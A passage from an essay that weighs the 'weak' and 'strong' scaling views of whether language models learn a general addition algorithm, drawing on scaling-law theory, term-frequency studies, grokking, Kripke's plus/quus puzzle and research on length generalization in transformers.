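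Proponents of the weak view reply that short sums don't require a general circuit. A model could memorize the two-digit sums. For three-digit sums, the shortcut of looking only one column ahead gets the hundreds digit wrong in 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5 per cent of random cases, such as 147 + 255. Once a model has learned the shortcut, the full rule can lower the loss only on those sums. The main argument of the strong view is that a general rule is still easier to learn.

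### Scaling laws as interpolation on a manifold

Sharma and Kaplan's theory, from the same period as the loss argument, goes beyond what training rewards and treats the smooth fall in loss as a sign that networks are interpolating. They start from the common belief that networks compress their inputs, which may have thousands of dimensions, onto a surface with far fewer, called the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension *d* is roughly the number of independent quantities that matter for the prediction. They propose that a larger network cuts this manifold into smaller cells and fits a simple function in each.

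The formula follows from counting cells. Cut a *d*-dimensional cube into small cubes of side *s*, and there are *N* = *s*^(−*d*) of them. Suppose that the network has about one cell per parameter and fits a flat, sloping piece in each cell. If the true function is smooth, the error within a cell is proportional to *s*². The loss grows as the square of the error, so

loss ∝ *s*⁴ = *N*^(−4/*d*).

The scaling exponent α is then about 4/*d*. At *d* = 4, doubling the parameters halves the loss. The loss falls much more slowly at higher dimensions, because halving the width of the cells takes 2^*d* times as many parameters. Language models have an exponent of about 0.076, which would make *d* about 53. At that exponent, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

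Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). With *D* training examples spread over the manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as *D*^(−1/*d*). If the true function and the network's approximation of it both change little over short distances, the error must shrink too. This is close to a literal statement of the weak view that scale fills the gaps between examples.

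Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory where they could control the dimension, by training networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The prediction, 4/α, closely matched the dimension they measured. It also matched for a simple image classifier. But in a small GPT-2 language model they measured a dimension of at least 90, while the formula gave 53. They point out that this does not contradict the theory, because their derivation gives only a lower bound on the exponent α.

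Later work has not strengthened the theory as an account of language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one of at least three rival explanations, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) calls it unclear how such theories carry over to language models. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) says that no earlier theory could predict the exponent for any modern language model trained on natural text. Its own theory uses two measurable properties of text: how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context (with exponent γ), and how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance (with exponent β). The predicted exponent for data is γ/(2β). This fit models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.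 In this account, which does not involve cells on a manifold, more data helps mainly because it lets a model use tokens further back.

Even if the manifold theory were right about language, it would explain less about addition than it seems to. It assumes that test problems come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it makes no prediction about operands longer than any in training. It also assumes a smooth function, and whether addition is smooth depends on how numbers are represented. Addition is smooth as an operation on quantities, where a single flat piece fits it everywhere, but as an operation on digits it has many jumps, such as when an operand grows by 1 and the sum goes from 99,999 to 100,000.

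Sharma and Kaplan also note that the loss can fall much faster than their formula predicts when the true function has a simple structure. In one experiment, the teacher was a sum of functions that each took different inputs. The students learned these functions separately, and the exponent depended only on the largest one. Few functions have a simpler structure than addition, so this exception may well apply to it. Bahri and colleagues, who include Kaplan, also don't draw the weak view's conclusion from the theory. They suggest that the right mix of algorithms, models and data might produce "emergent" behaviour at new scales, and cite GPT-3's few-shot learning as a case.

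### Common numbers and rare numbers

The most direct early evidence for the weak view came from counting how often numbers appear in training text. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's data, so Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) used three models from the research group EleutherAI in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. EleutherAI had published its 800-gigabyte training set, the Pile. The largest model, GPT-J-6B, had 6 billion parameters. The questions had the form "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number under 100 and the second between 1 and 50.

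For each first operand, they counted its appearances anywhere in the Pile and averaged the model's accuracy over all the second operands. Their performance gap is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first operands minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth:

Δ = Acc(top 10%) − Acc(bottom 10%).

A model that applies a rule for multiplication should multiply 23 about as accurately as 24, however often each number appears in text. GPT-J's accuracy on these two numbers differed by more than 20 percentage points. The table gives its accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points. In the last two columns, the prompt used the symbol "#" in place of the word "plus", and the model had to infer the operation from the examples.

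| Examples in prompt | Multiplication | Gap | Addition | Gap | Addition written "#" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | – | – |
| 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 70.8 | 91.4 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 24.8 |
| 8 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 89.6 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 38.5 |

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6 per cent of multiplications right for the most common numbers and at most 22.4 per cent for the rarest. The results with "#" are also evidence against the view that GPT-J had a general ability to add, because even with sixteen examples it solved only about a quarter of the sums, though it solved most of them when the prompt said "plus".

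Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the test on the Pythia models, which were built for such comparisons. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order, with copies saved throughout training. With four examples in the prompt, the gap for multiplication at the end of training was 8.6 points at 160 million parameters, 12.8 at 1 billion, 66.0 at 2.8 billion and 75.6 at 12 billion. In the largest model, the gap also grew during training, from 13.2 points about a tenth of the way through to 47.0 a little before halfway and 75.6 at the end.

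Scale made the Pythia models more dependent on common numbers, but this does not necessarily count against the strong view. The small models hardly ever answered correctly, and a model that fails on everything has no gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. Any model that improves from zero to perfect accuracy, and learns the common cases first, will show a gap that widens and then closes. The Pythia models had only reached the stage where the gap widens. Testing whether it closes requires tasks that a model has nearly mastered.

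Razeghi and colleagues tested one such task. GPT-J converted decades to years with 99.6 per cent accuracy and no gap when given eight examples, while its conversions of years to months were 45.4 per cent correct, with a gap of 55 points. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and the researchers thought the model had probably generalized in the way they were testing. This shows that dependence on frequency can disappear when the rule is easy enough, although any gap must vanish as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, whatever method the model uses.

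*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent in digits, 36.4 in English words, 17.9 in Spanish and 6.8 in Italian, and every model followed that order. The study attributes the differences to how much of its circuitry for digits a model also uses for words. They would also arise if accuracy depended on the amount of training data, since sums in digits must be far more common than sums in English words, and those more common than sums in Italian. The study's figures don't test this explanation, and the models' weaker Italian in general could cause part of the drop.

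### Other explanations for the gap

Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim, and the gap in accuracy has another obvious possible cause. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Most people would also do better on 10 × 37 than on 83 × 37. Round numbers make addition easier too, because adding 20 never produces a carry from the units column. Some of the gap would therefore appear even in a model or person whose accuracy didn't depend on frequency. Difficulty can't easily explain the difference between 23 and 24, but the study doesn't separate the effects of difficulty and frequency for the numbers as a whole.

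The gap for addition is also much smaller, at about 16 points. GPT-J still solved most sums with the rarest operands, so its addition seems unlikely to be mere retrieval. Even the least frequent of these numbers appears in the Pile on the order of millions of times, so numbers under 100 are an unlikely place to find the gaps between examples that the weak view describes, though we can't tell from counts of single numbers how many sums the Pile contains.

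Another possibility is that GPT-J ran a real algorithm, but on poor inputs. A network turns each token into a list of values, its embedding, before calculating anything. If training leaves a rare number with an imprecise embedding, even a perfect addition algorithm will sometimes give the wrong answer. Something like this happens with facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that how often the subject and object of a fact appear together strongly predicts whether a model represents their relation in a simple linear form.

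In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues tested the idea for arithmetic in models that have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. They trained a simple decoder to recover each number's value from its embedding, and for most models it was almost always right, even for numbers left out of its training. Depending on the model, between 0 and 41 per cent of arithmetic errors involved numbers the decoder misread. In the smallest Llama 3 model, it misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting those embeddings to fit the general pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving these numbers from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent.

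So bad inputs cause some mistakes, but in every model tested, most errors involved numbers that the decoder read correctly. The list of four also fits poorly with the theory that rare numbers are blurred, since 0 and 4 must be among the most common numbers in any text. These models are newer than GPT-J, and all but one of the eight tested on addition failed on fewer than 3 per cent of sums with operands below 500. With so few errors, accuracy on short sums can't differ much between common and rare numbers. Both scaling views are consistent with this, because web text covers short sums well.

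### What the weak view predicts

Tests with longer operands can distinguish the weak view from the idea that the model has a good algorithm but reads its inputs imprecisely. A model that reads digits in groups of three can write a 15-digit number with five tokens, all of them familiar from shorter numbers. If the model has an algorithm that works at any length and its inputs are clear, it should add such numbers correctly. On the weak view it should fail, because long sums are rare in training even when their tokens are common.

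On the weak scaling view, a model should be more accurate on sums that have more similar examples in the training data, provided the data covers sums of that length. Models should first get sums right when they have common notations, common operands and short carry chains. Larger models trained on more data should then get rarer kinds right too, as the forum commenter expected of GPT-4.

On the weak view, a model's accuracy should collapse almost as soon as sums exceed the lengths in its training data. A larger model trained on the same sums should fail at nearly the same length, and only training on longer examples would raise that limit. Suppose a model trained on sums of up to 10 digits gets 99 per cent of the 10-digit ones right. If it has learned a rule and makes errors at a constant rate per column, it should get about 98.5 per cent (0.99^1.5) of 15-digit sums right, whereas the weak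 view predicts a score close to zero.

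## The strong scaling view, that the best predictor is an addition algorithm

On the strong scaling view, a large enough model correctly adds numbers much longer than any in its training data, because the most efficient way to predict many varied sums is to compute them. Gwern Branwen argued for the general idea behind this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay prompted by GPT-3.

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is about intelligence as a whole. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that they can keep enlarging, such as the transformer, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as "the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". In the essay's weak version, which Gwern attributes to the AI company DeepMind, researchers must still find the right algorithms by copying the brain module by module, though each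 module improves with scale. So Gwern's weak hypothesis has little to do with the forum comment's weak view, which is about interpolation.

The claim about addition could be true even if Gwern's is false, since a circuit for adding long numbers would not make a model intelligent. The reverse is also possible, since a very intelligent model might need to write something down to add two 15-digit numbers, as almost everyone does. The addition claim is much easier to test. Gwern's is more open to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's falsifiability objection, since the essay's answer to the question of what larger models would learn is "I don't know."

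### How a general method could replace memorization

*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a large network as an ensemble of many sub-models, each with its own way of predicting the text. Sub-models that memorize or rely on superficial features are the quickest to learn. Memorizing sums also takes less space at first. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of them in the space that an abstract addition algorithm would need. But internet text contains far more sums than that, and a sub-model that memorized them all would be enormous. Eventually, perhaps suddenly, the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums accurately "just is arithmetic".

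Gwern's examples of this kind of change include the video games CoinRun and Procgen. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve those levels individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to generalize to new levels. Gwern expects something similar with algorithms. Many slightly different procedures are hard to learn separately, so a model trained on them will learn something more generic. This may be the best reason to expect more from a language model than from a network trained only on sums. Web text also contains subtraction, columns of figures, computer code and explanations of how to carry, and a single method of lining up digits could help predict all of them.

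The essay doesn't specify how much scale this would take. In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern wrote that a GPT model benefits from learning to reason only after it has memorized a vast number of facts, because facts lower the loss much more often. Supporters of the weak view make much the same argument about long sums, but Gwern thinks it shows only that reasoning is delayed.

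### The compression argument in numbers

A complete table of sums grows very quickly with the length of the operands. The following table compares the storage the answers would take with the size of GPT-3's weights, about 2.8 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits per weight.

| Operands below | Ordered pairs | Bits per answer | Bits for all answers | Share of GPT-3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 11 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 0.0004 per cent |
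| 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | 18 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 6 per cent |
| 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 34 | 3.4 × 10²¹ | over a billion times too large |

The school method needs far fewer bits. A single column has 100 pairs of digits and two possible incoming carries, which makes 200 cases, each with a digit to write and a carry to pass on. At five bits per case, these take 1,000 bits, plus instructions for moving from one column to the next. The total doesn't depend on how long the numbers are.

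No training set contains 10²⁰ sums, so the fairer comparison is between the rule and a list of the sums that a model has actually seen. Minimum description length, a principle that the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes this comparison precise. Among the hypotheses *H* that could account for the data *D*, it selects the one with the smallest total

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

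where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. If the hypothesis gives the right answer a probability *p*, stating that answer takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is the same penalty that language models train on, in different units.

If, in line with Gwern's guess, an addition circuit takes up as much space as 50,000 three-digit sums, or 550,000 bits, then a list is the shorter description for fewer than 50,000 distinct sums. At a million sums, the list is twenty times as long as the circuit. A learner biased toward short descriptions should therefore switch from the list to the rule as the data grows. GPT-3 may not have reached that point, because OpenAI's search of its training data suggests that the data contained only about 8,500 distinct three-digit additions in the forms searched. Sums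 of other lengths, subtractions and sums in prose would also push the learner toward the rule, by an unknown amount.

The same calculation gives less support to the full carry rule. A model that looks only one column ahead can determine the hundreds digit unless the tens digits add up to 9. This happens one time in ten, and the model then lacks about one bit of information about whether a carry is coming. On average, the shortcut adds 0.1 bits per sum to the loss on that digit, while memorizing adds 11 bits per sum. A million three-digit sums would therefore justify only about 100,000 bits of extra machinery for the longer carries. The pressure to stop memorizing is about a hundred times stronger than the pressure to replace a good shortcut with the complete rule.

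### What gradient training would have to do

Training lowers the loss, which corresponds to *L*(*D* | *H*). It does not directly minimize the length of the hypothesis, and developers fix the number of weights in advance. The compression argument therefore applies only if something else in training favours simple solutions. One candidate is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Random noise during training may have a similar effect.

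The rule must also be simple for the network, which may differ from what is simple for a person. Because training changes the weights in small steps, there must be a path from the list to the rule along which a partly built rule improves predictions, or at least doesn't make them worse.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges that the argument could fail in practice. Learning the general methods might take more text than exists, models might use all their capacity on surface patterns and facts, or abstraction might require an entirely different architecture. In an appendix, Gwern writes that a model will learn abilities of this kind only if it is rich enough to compute them, the data include rare cases on which easier solutions fail, and training lasts long enough.

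### Grokking

Small transformers can switch from memorizing answers to using a rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained them on tables for operations in modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, the size they usually used, 50 + 60 comes to 13, because the count starts again at 97. They gave the network some of the equations in a table and tested it on the rest, a task they compared to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

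In their best-known example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, its accuracy barely improved for 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly perfect by about a million. Power and colleagues called this late generalization "grokking". Weight decay made generalization much easier. In tests on another operation, it more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to the training.

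The network failed to learn some rules that have short formulas. It memorized the training examples for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, for instance, but never generalized in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

The compression argument also suggests that grokking should not be unique to neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions. They suggest it may occur in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both complexity and error, roughly the two terms in Rissanen's formula.

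### How a small transformer adds modulo 113

Good test scores alone don't show what a network has learned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) therefore studied the weights of a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113 to work out its algorithm. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same split and gives the counts as about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing.

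The network adds by rotation:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* becomes the point at angle *wa*, which the network stores as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 to a number moves its point 14/113 of the way round.
2. It adds the two angles, using the school identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
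3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It repeats this at several frequencies, adds up the results for each *c*, and favours the answer with the highest total.

A full turn of the circle corresponds to 113, so sums start again from 0 when they reach 113. For 100 + 50, the combined angle goes past a full turn and ends at the same point as 37.

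The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely distinguishes some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

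They checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence that the network had learned a rule.

The network's internals also changed more gradually than its test scores. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized answers. The rotation circuit then formed over the next 8,000 passes, while the test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only after that, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

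The network had ample room to keep memorizing. Its stated dimensions imply roughly 226,000 weights, and the 3,830 training answers amount to only about 26,000 bits. So a preference for simpler solutions can produce a rule long before memorized answers would fill the network. This is more favourable to the strong view than Gwern's suggestion that there would be too many sums to memorize. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly attributes the switch to the relative efficiency of memorizing and generalizing circuits.

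But something must produce this preference. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization, which pushes a network towards simpler solutions. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division example, so other features of training can apparently provide enough of that pressure. Training settings may also affect which rule a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different settings produced different circuits for the same task.

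### Why grokking is not extrapolation

A network that adds modulo 113 has a separate token for each number from 0 to 112. Its input contains no digits, and it has no token for 113, so it can't be tested on larger numbers. The training pairs are also a random sample of the whole addition table, so every test pair is a new problem of a kind that the training data covers. In the terms of the scaling dispute, grokking is interpolation, although the network interpolates by using a rule.

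Because the tokens have no internal structure, the network cannot distinguish some different operations. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer trained on modular multiplication reduces it to addition, using logarithms. Such a network has learned the structure of one finite table, regardless of what the symbols stand for.

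Modular addition also leaves out carrying between columns, the hardest part of adding long numbers, because its numbers are not split into columns. Grokking therefore supports only the strong view's claim that training can replace a list of answers with an algorithm. The strong view also claims that the algorithm works on lengths missing from the training data, which a finite table cannot test.

### Plus and quus

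There is a philosophical reason to doubt the second half. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and who now works out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

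Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. The number 57 is arbitrary, but Kripke notes that some such number must exist for everyone, as Jackman recounts in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*.

Kripke asked whether any fact about people makes it true that they mean plus rather than quus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, this is a question about what meaning consists in, and only incidentally about how anyone could know. The question about a language model is the more practical one of which function training will produce. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) connects the two questions directly, treating the training data as the equivalent of the person's past sums.

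Suppose the training data contains only sums of up to nine digits. Addition fits all of them, and so does any function that matches addition on sums of up to nine digits but gives nonsense for longer ones. Both have the same loss on every training example, so *L*(*D* | *H*) is the same for both, and more sums of the same lengths won't change that. The strong view's prediction about longer sums therefore depends entirely on *L*(*H*), the bias towards simple rules.

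Kripke considered and rejected the obvious reply to the sceptic, that plus is simpler than quus. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a teaching handout on Kripke, points out that quus needs a special clause that plus does not. Simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses about something they cannot observe, such as electrons, but Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about meaning to form hypotheses about.

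That rejection matters less for a trained network, which gives a definite output for every sum it can take in. The strong view requires only the causal claim that training tends to produce simpler functions. Kripke also described "skaddition", which matches addition for all numbers small enough for a person ever to add. Similarly, a model that matched addition for every sum it could take in would satisfy the strong view, even if its algorithm didn't extend to all numbers.

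Barman and colleagues are not persuaded by the appeal to built-in biases. They accept that people can program transformers with particular procedures, but argue that this does not show the models can learn to follow new rules.

A more specific difficulty is that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists whether and how simplicity can be measured objectively among the main problems with the idea. In a language that has a basic word for quus but not for plus, the definition of plus needs an extra clause. For a transformer, the "language" is its layers and weights, and the rules that are simple in it can look strange to people, such as adding by using sines and cosines at five frequencies.

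A rule limited to the trained lengths could well be the simpler one in that language. A computer program that adds numbers of any length needs an extra line to make it stop at nine digits, but a transformer may need nothing extra. If it identifies digits by their positions and the training data never uses the tenth position, it never learns what to do there, much as Marcus's network never learned to produce an odd number. The general rule would need a way to line up digits at any position and a way to pass a carry across any number of columns within a fixed number of layers. How simply a transformer can do either depends on its architecture. Gwern similarly says that networks that learn to imitate a simple computer would generalize perfectly only if they could work "iteratively or recurrently".

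Supporters of the strong view can reply that the training data covers sums of one to nine digits, so a model with a separate method for each length would store nearly the same rule nine times. One shared rule would be shorter. This is the best argument that compression favours a rule for every length. But the data contains only nine lengths, even if it has millions of sums at each, and in Gwern's video-game example hundreds of levels were not enough. Gwern also notes that a network trained on pictures of dogs and cats can learn to recognize each separately, without learning what the animals have in common. Such a network would be no help in recognizing ferrets, but its training never required that.

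### What the strong view predicts

On the strong view, accuracy on held-out lengths becomes high at some scale and stays high. A model trained on sums of up to nine digits should then add 15-digit numbers almost as reliably as nine-digit ones. Its higher accuracy on common operands and familiar notation should also largely disappear, since the same rule applies to all operands and notations.

The view is consistent with complete failure below that scale, so one model that fails on long sums does not refute it. Better evidence against it would be a series of models, each many times larger than the last and trained on sums of the same lengths, that all stopped adding correctly at about the same length. Someone could still reply that the next model would succeed, so it helps that the forum comment named GPT-5.

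Research on grokking suggests that signs of a general algorithm might appear before a model can generalize. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when a network would start to generalize. But once they knew the final algorithm, they could look back through training and see its circuit forming thousands of passes before test accuracy rose. If large language models learn general addition in the same way, researchers should be able to find part of a length-independent circuit in models that still fail on every held-out length.

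## Whether a transformer can hold and learn a rule for numbers of any length

The strong view is right only if some setting of a transformer's weights can add long numbers and training finds that setting. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) examined the first requirement separately by having an AI agent write addition circuits directly into a model's weights, without training the model on sums.

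### Addition circuits written by an agent

The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It worked on two small open models, the 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which read and write numbers one digit at a time. It left the existing weights unchanged and added new neurons and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from other tokens. In each session it could run the model 50 times, with up to 512 prompts per run, but only on sums of up to 12 digits. For longer sums it could check the model's accuracy at each length but could not see the problems.

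The agent had five sessions with each model. All ten finished models answered every problem correctly in a sealed test of 100 sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits. The original 1.5B model had answered at most 2 per cent correctly at any length from 17 digits up.

For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 25,600 practice sums, also of up to 12 digits, using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. On validation problems, it scored 91.5 per cent on sums of 1 to 12 digits, 13.0 per cent on 13 to 20 digits and 0.0 per cent on 21 to 30. This was the best of four training configurations, tried with only one random seed (the number that sets the randomness in training), and Rivadeneira Quintero acknowledges that better methods exist for training models to handle longer sums. The result does show that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to teach a model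 a much better rule that it is able to hold.

One of the circuits uses 330 neurons and 90 attention heads in six layers. It works in four steps:

1. It measures how many digits the operands have.
2. It uses that length to fetch the two digits in the column it is about to write.
3. It checks a window of columns to the right for any that produce a carry or would pass one on.
4. It adds the two digits and the incoming carry, and writes the last digit of the total.

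The agent knew how to add before it started, so its success is no evidence that training would find such a circuit. The circuits also have a finite window, so a run of 5 to 8 neighbouring columns that each add up to 9 can make one fail, as the agent acknowledged in its session reports. Even 444,445 + 555,555 contains a run of five. In random sums, the 3,000 test problems would contain about 0.3 such runs on average, so a perfect score is almost no evidence that the circuits can handle them. The agent had in effect written a longer version of the shortcut that looks one column ahead. Some of the added parts also calculate at higher numerical precision than these models normally use.

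A complete rule for addition need not be limited to a fixed window of columns. Whether a carry enters a column depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9. If they add up to 10 or more, a carry enters, and otherwise none does. An attention head can search every earlier position at once, so the number of layers need not grow with the length of the carry chain. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives a program for ordinary left-to-right addition that a transformer could run at any length, provided that each digit has a label showing its column. The paper's theory allows infinitely large weights, which let attention pick out one position among any number of others. Real weights are finite, so a real transformer should fail at some length, but the written circuits show that this length can be well beyond 15 digits.

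### Why ordinary training misses the rule

A transformer has no built-in way to represent the order of tokens, so developers add information about each token's position. In the simplest scheme, absolute positions, the model learns a separate list of values for each position in the input. If no training example reaches the 40th position, the values for that position stay at their random starting values. In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) trained a model with absolute positions on sums of up to five digits, and its accuracy dropped sharply at six.

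Making sure that training used every position did not fix plain addition in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. They packed several sums into each training input and shifted them at random, much as developers do when they train language models on text. The models still did no better than chance on problems five or more tokens longer than the training examples.

Sabbaghi and colleagues tried something similar by adding zeros to the end of both operands, so that 23 + 45 might become 23,000 + 45,000. The model learned these shifted sums almost perfectly but failed on real 10-digit sums, and most of its errors were in the last digit. In training, the last digit had always been 0 whenever the leftmost places were in use, and the model had learned that pattern. Marcus's network made much the same mistake after training only on even numbers.

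The model must also align digits that belong in the same column. In 234 + 567, with one digit per token, the 7 comes four tokens after the 4. For two nine-digit numbers the gap is 10 tokens, and for two 15-digit numbers it is 16. An attention head that has learned to look back up to 10 tokens has not been trained to look back 16. To align digits at every length, the model has to work out the gap from the length of the numbers.

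Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, found that alignment matters even at lengths the training data covers. They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on only 1,000 sums at a time. With numbers written in the usual way, the 220-million-parameter version barely learned two-digit addition and got no five-digit sums right. Separating the digits with spaces helped, but accuracy still fell to zero by 15 digits. When a label after each digit gave its place value, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", accuracy was close to 100 per cent at up to 15 digits.

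More data made up for most of this difference. With 10 million examples, T5 got over 99.9 per cent of 30-digit sums right in almost every notation, and 97.9 per cent in the usual notation. The weak view predicts this, since the training data covered those lengths. The same models failed on numbers longer than those in their training data, despite the labels. After training on sums of up to 15 digits, three sizes of T5 all scored zero at 20 digits.

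One of the errors that Nogueira and colleagues printed shows how this can happen. A model trained on up to 30 digits had to write a 60-digit sum. It labelled the first 23 digits of its answer correctly, from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped the next ten columns and continued in the correct order from 10e27 to the end. Skipping those columns made the answer wrong regardless of how well the model could add individual digits.

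Writing the answer's first digit first adds to the difficulty, because that digit may depend on the last digits of the operands. Each of these problems can hide the ones that follow, so *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* examined them one at a time. Its tiny models trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums. Together these sums contain all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so the models had seen every single-column calculation that a longer sum requires.

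The models got 92 per cent of two-digit sums right, but only 0.08 per cent when the same sums had an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. Training on both layouts raised this to 44 per cent, but the models still got no genuine three-digit sums right when no carry entered the hundreds column. The hundreds digit of the answer had been 0 or 1 in every training example, and the models treated it as a signal for a carry. After training on extra examples aimed at this mistake, they got the top two digits right in 69 per cent of those sums, but the lower digits were also right in only 5 per cent of these cases. Further examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised the share of fully correct answers to between 54 and 70 per cent, depending on the carries involved. Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit.

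Learning every step of the school method was evidently not enough, because the models hadn't learned how to combine the steps in a sum with more digits. But the test is harsh, because training data with numbers of only one length gives no evidence that length can vary. Zhou and colleagues found the same thing with a much easier task, counting from one number to another. Models trained on sequences of many lengths, up to 60 numbers, counted almost perfectly to length 150, but models trained on a single length could not go beyond it.

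### Remedies

The oldest of the common remedies is to reverse the answer, so that the model writes the ones digit first and can add in the same order as a person does on paper. Zhou and colleagues credit Lee and colleagues (2023) with observing that transformers learn this order more easily. The model can also work out the carry from the digit it just wrote. If a column contains 8 and 6 and the model wrote 4, the total must have been 14, so the next column receives a 1.

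Reversal doesn't solve the alignment problem, and in one case it made extrapolation worse. Nogueira and colleagues trained the 220-million-parameter T5 on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested it on 60-digit numbers. It got 86.2 per cent of additions right in the usual order and none in reverse. They suspected that a model writing in reverse tends to stop at the longest length in its training data, whereas in the usual order, with their labels, it has to set the full length of the answer at the start.

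Index hints deal with alignment directly. Zhou and colleagues put a matching letter before each digit of the same column, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7. To find the digits for column b, the model searches for the letter b, however far away it is, and reads what follows. With hints, models extrapolated on random sums in both writing orders. They then tested sums with the longest possible carry chain, such as 381 + 619 = 1,000, at a length of 50 digits. Most models got these right in reverse order once their training sums were longer than 40 digits, but none extrapolated in the usual order. However, hints double the length of the answer, and the forum commenter's GPT-5 would not find them in ordinary text.

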